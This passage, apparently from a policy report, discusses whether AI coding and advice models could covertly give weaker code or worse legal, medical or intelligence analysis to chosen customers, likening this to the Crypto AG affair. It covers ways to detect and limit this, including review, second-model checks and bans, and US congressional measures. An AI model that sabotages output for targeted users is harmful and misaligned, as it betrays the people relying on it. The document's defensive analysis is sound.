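Spies have successfully sold deliberately weakened technology to chosen customers before. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines for governments, in 1970. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to others. More than 120 countries bought its machines over the years. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept its share until 2018.

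The scheme worked partly because its owners, American and German agencies, were already intercepting foreign governments' messages and knew exactly how the cipher was weak. They could read the traffic without breaking into anything or leaving a trace. A saboteur who relies on flawed programs, however, has to find each one and break in, which may leave records that investigators can follow.

A hosted language model resembles Crypto AG more than a downloaded one does, because the developer can keep both the requests customers send and the code it returns. It would then know which customer had received which flaw. A developer whose weights run on someone else's computers sees neither the requests nor the code. Self-hosting deprives the developer of a list of victims, though it doesn't make the code safer. In the example above, knowing the victims mattered more than the gap itself.

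Crypto AG's customers also had trouble checking their machines, because a government with a rigged one had no secure version to compare it with. Many buyers trusted the company because it came from a neutral country, a reputation Chinese models don't have in Washington. With an open model, the same file determines how the model treats friends and targets, so anyone can compare the two by changing a name in the prompt. If somebody discovers a suspicious pattern in 2030, researchers can still test the weights that Alibaba published years earlier.

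Even Crypto AG struggled to keep its secret from its own staff. Miller recounts that in 1977 the company dismissed an engineer after American eavesdroppers suddenly could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. The engineer had visited Damascus to deal with complaints and had apparently repaired the machines. A model's developer would face the same risk from any employee who looked closely at the training data.

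Crypto AG's owners needed to control only the supplier, and each new sale then extended their reach with little extra effort. This part of the comparison holds fully for a company whose model writes code for thousands of customers, and without a salesperson, the model can pick out the targets itself.

### Advice that nobody can attack

A worse answer to a legal or medical question can do harm without the saboteur finding the flaw or even knowing it exists. If a model leaves a drug interaction out of its advice to a clinic, a patient may suffer as soon as a doctor relies on that advice. Banerjee and Aarne mention intelligence systems that consistently underestimate an adversary, and briefings that favor an adversary's interests.

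Such answers are also harder to grade. A tester can attack a web application to see whether it leaks users' secrets, but no similar test can show that an assessment of a foreign navy is too optimistic. Two good analysts may disagree about such an assessment, and a cautious answer may look like a weak one. The customer may also never learn that a bad summary led to a bad decision.

There is little evidence on this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results for factual questions show that a description of the user can affect more than code. But none of the tests of Chinese models described here measured whether the models give American customers worse legal, medical or intelligence analysis than other customers on the same task. Refusal rates can't substitute for that measurement.

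Researchers could start with tasks that have checkable answers. They could give a model a long contract containing ten unusual clauses, ask for one summary on behalf of a US cabinet department and another on behalf of a football club, and count how many of the clauses each summary leaves out. Medical examiners' questions would work the same way.

For intelligence analysis, researchers could ask the model for the probability of events whose outcomes will soon be known. A common measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the model gives an event a 60% chance for a neutral user and 40% for an American analyst, and the event happens, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. A single forecast proves nothing, but a consistent difference over several hundred would be a gap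 in analytical quality, regardless of any political bias in the model.

### Where a customer can break the chain

The customer can interfere at several steps. The table shows how many of the 544 flawed components in the earlier example would remain if each measure worked as described.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | Flawed components left |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all signs of identity | The cue reaches the model | 380 |
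| Switching to a model with the same baseline and no gap | The model writes the flaw | 380 |
| Raising the share that review catches to 90%, for all code | Reviewers miss the flaw | 272 |
| Adding a second model that catches half of what review missed | Reviewers miss the flaw | 272 |

Removing identity from a short request is easy, because a developer can write "an administrator's console" and leave out whom it is for. It is much harder with an agent that reads a whole project, because somebody would have to replace names in headers, addresses and page titles and put them back later without breaking the program. Even without names, code for a missile's guidance system would still be recognizable. Removing identity also would not prevent the 380 flaws that the customer would have had anyway.

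Reviewing all code to the same standard catches both accidental and deliberate flaws, provided that reviewers can recognise them, and nobody has to guess the cue or decide whether a flaw was intended. Judging by Firouzi and Ghafari's results, catching 90% of flaws would take more than a scanner. A customer with limited money could reserve its best reviewers for logins, payments and internet-facing code. Examining only code from Chinese models would make less sense, because American models also often write insecure programs.

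A second model from another supplier can check the first one's code, or answer the same question so that a person can look into any disagreement. This is one of the few practical checks on legal or intelligence advice, which nobody can test by running an attack. But the suppliers have to be independent. Two products with different names may both be built on Kimi, and CrowdStrike found larger gaps in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Anyone who pairs models should therefore find out what each was built on.

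A ban acts earliest of these measures and is the only one that could stop a developer from widening the gap in a later version. If the replacement model has the same baseline and no gap, the ban removes 164 of the 544 flaws. If the replacement writes vulnerable code 27.2% of the time for everyone, the ban removes none, although the customer may still be safer if an attacker knew about the old flaws. A late ban can also be slow to carry out. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, though it could stop using most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

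### Restrictions and inquiries in Congress

The United States already has a partial ban on AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced by AGORA, orders the Defense Department to remove this AI and bars contractors from using it on contracts with the department. The Secretary of Defense can grant exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

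The law requires the Secretary only to consider a similar exclusion for other Chinese developers. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the ban as if it covered every system from China. Booz Allen also writes that the department has banned Chinese models, which may reflect steps the department took beyond what the law requires. The act also calls for guidelines to remove DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems, and for a Defense Department policy on AI security that deals with data poisoning.

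The mandatory part fits the test results poorly. It covers DeepSeek, whose model barely reacted to a US agency in Booz Allen's test, and leaves Qwen3-Coder to the Secretary's discretion. There may be other good reasons to exclude DeepSeek, such as data handling. The section also covers a contractor's own use of a model, but it does not cover code that another company wrote with a model and sold to the contractor.

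The House inquiry began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and the committees added DoorDash in July. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists the inquiry's subjects as the models' origin, data and training, and possible copying from American systems. Weaker code for disfavoured customers was a small part of the inquiry. The committees' report, published on 20 November, cites independent researchers on that point, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

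The two Republican chairmen made 12 recommendations, which would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. This may be the most useful proposal for buyers of finished software, because a ban or a choice of supplier has little effect if nobody knows which model is in use. However, a program that a model only helped write might need a separate record.

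The chairmen also want the government to support an American alternative that businesses can download and adapt. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The committees' recommendations are not law, and American companies remained largely free to use Chinese models outside government work.
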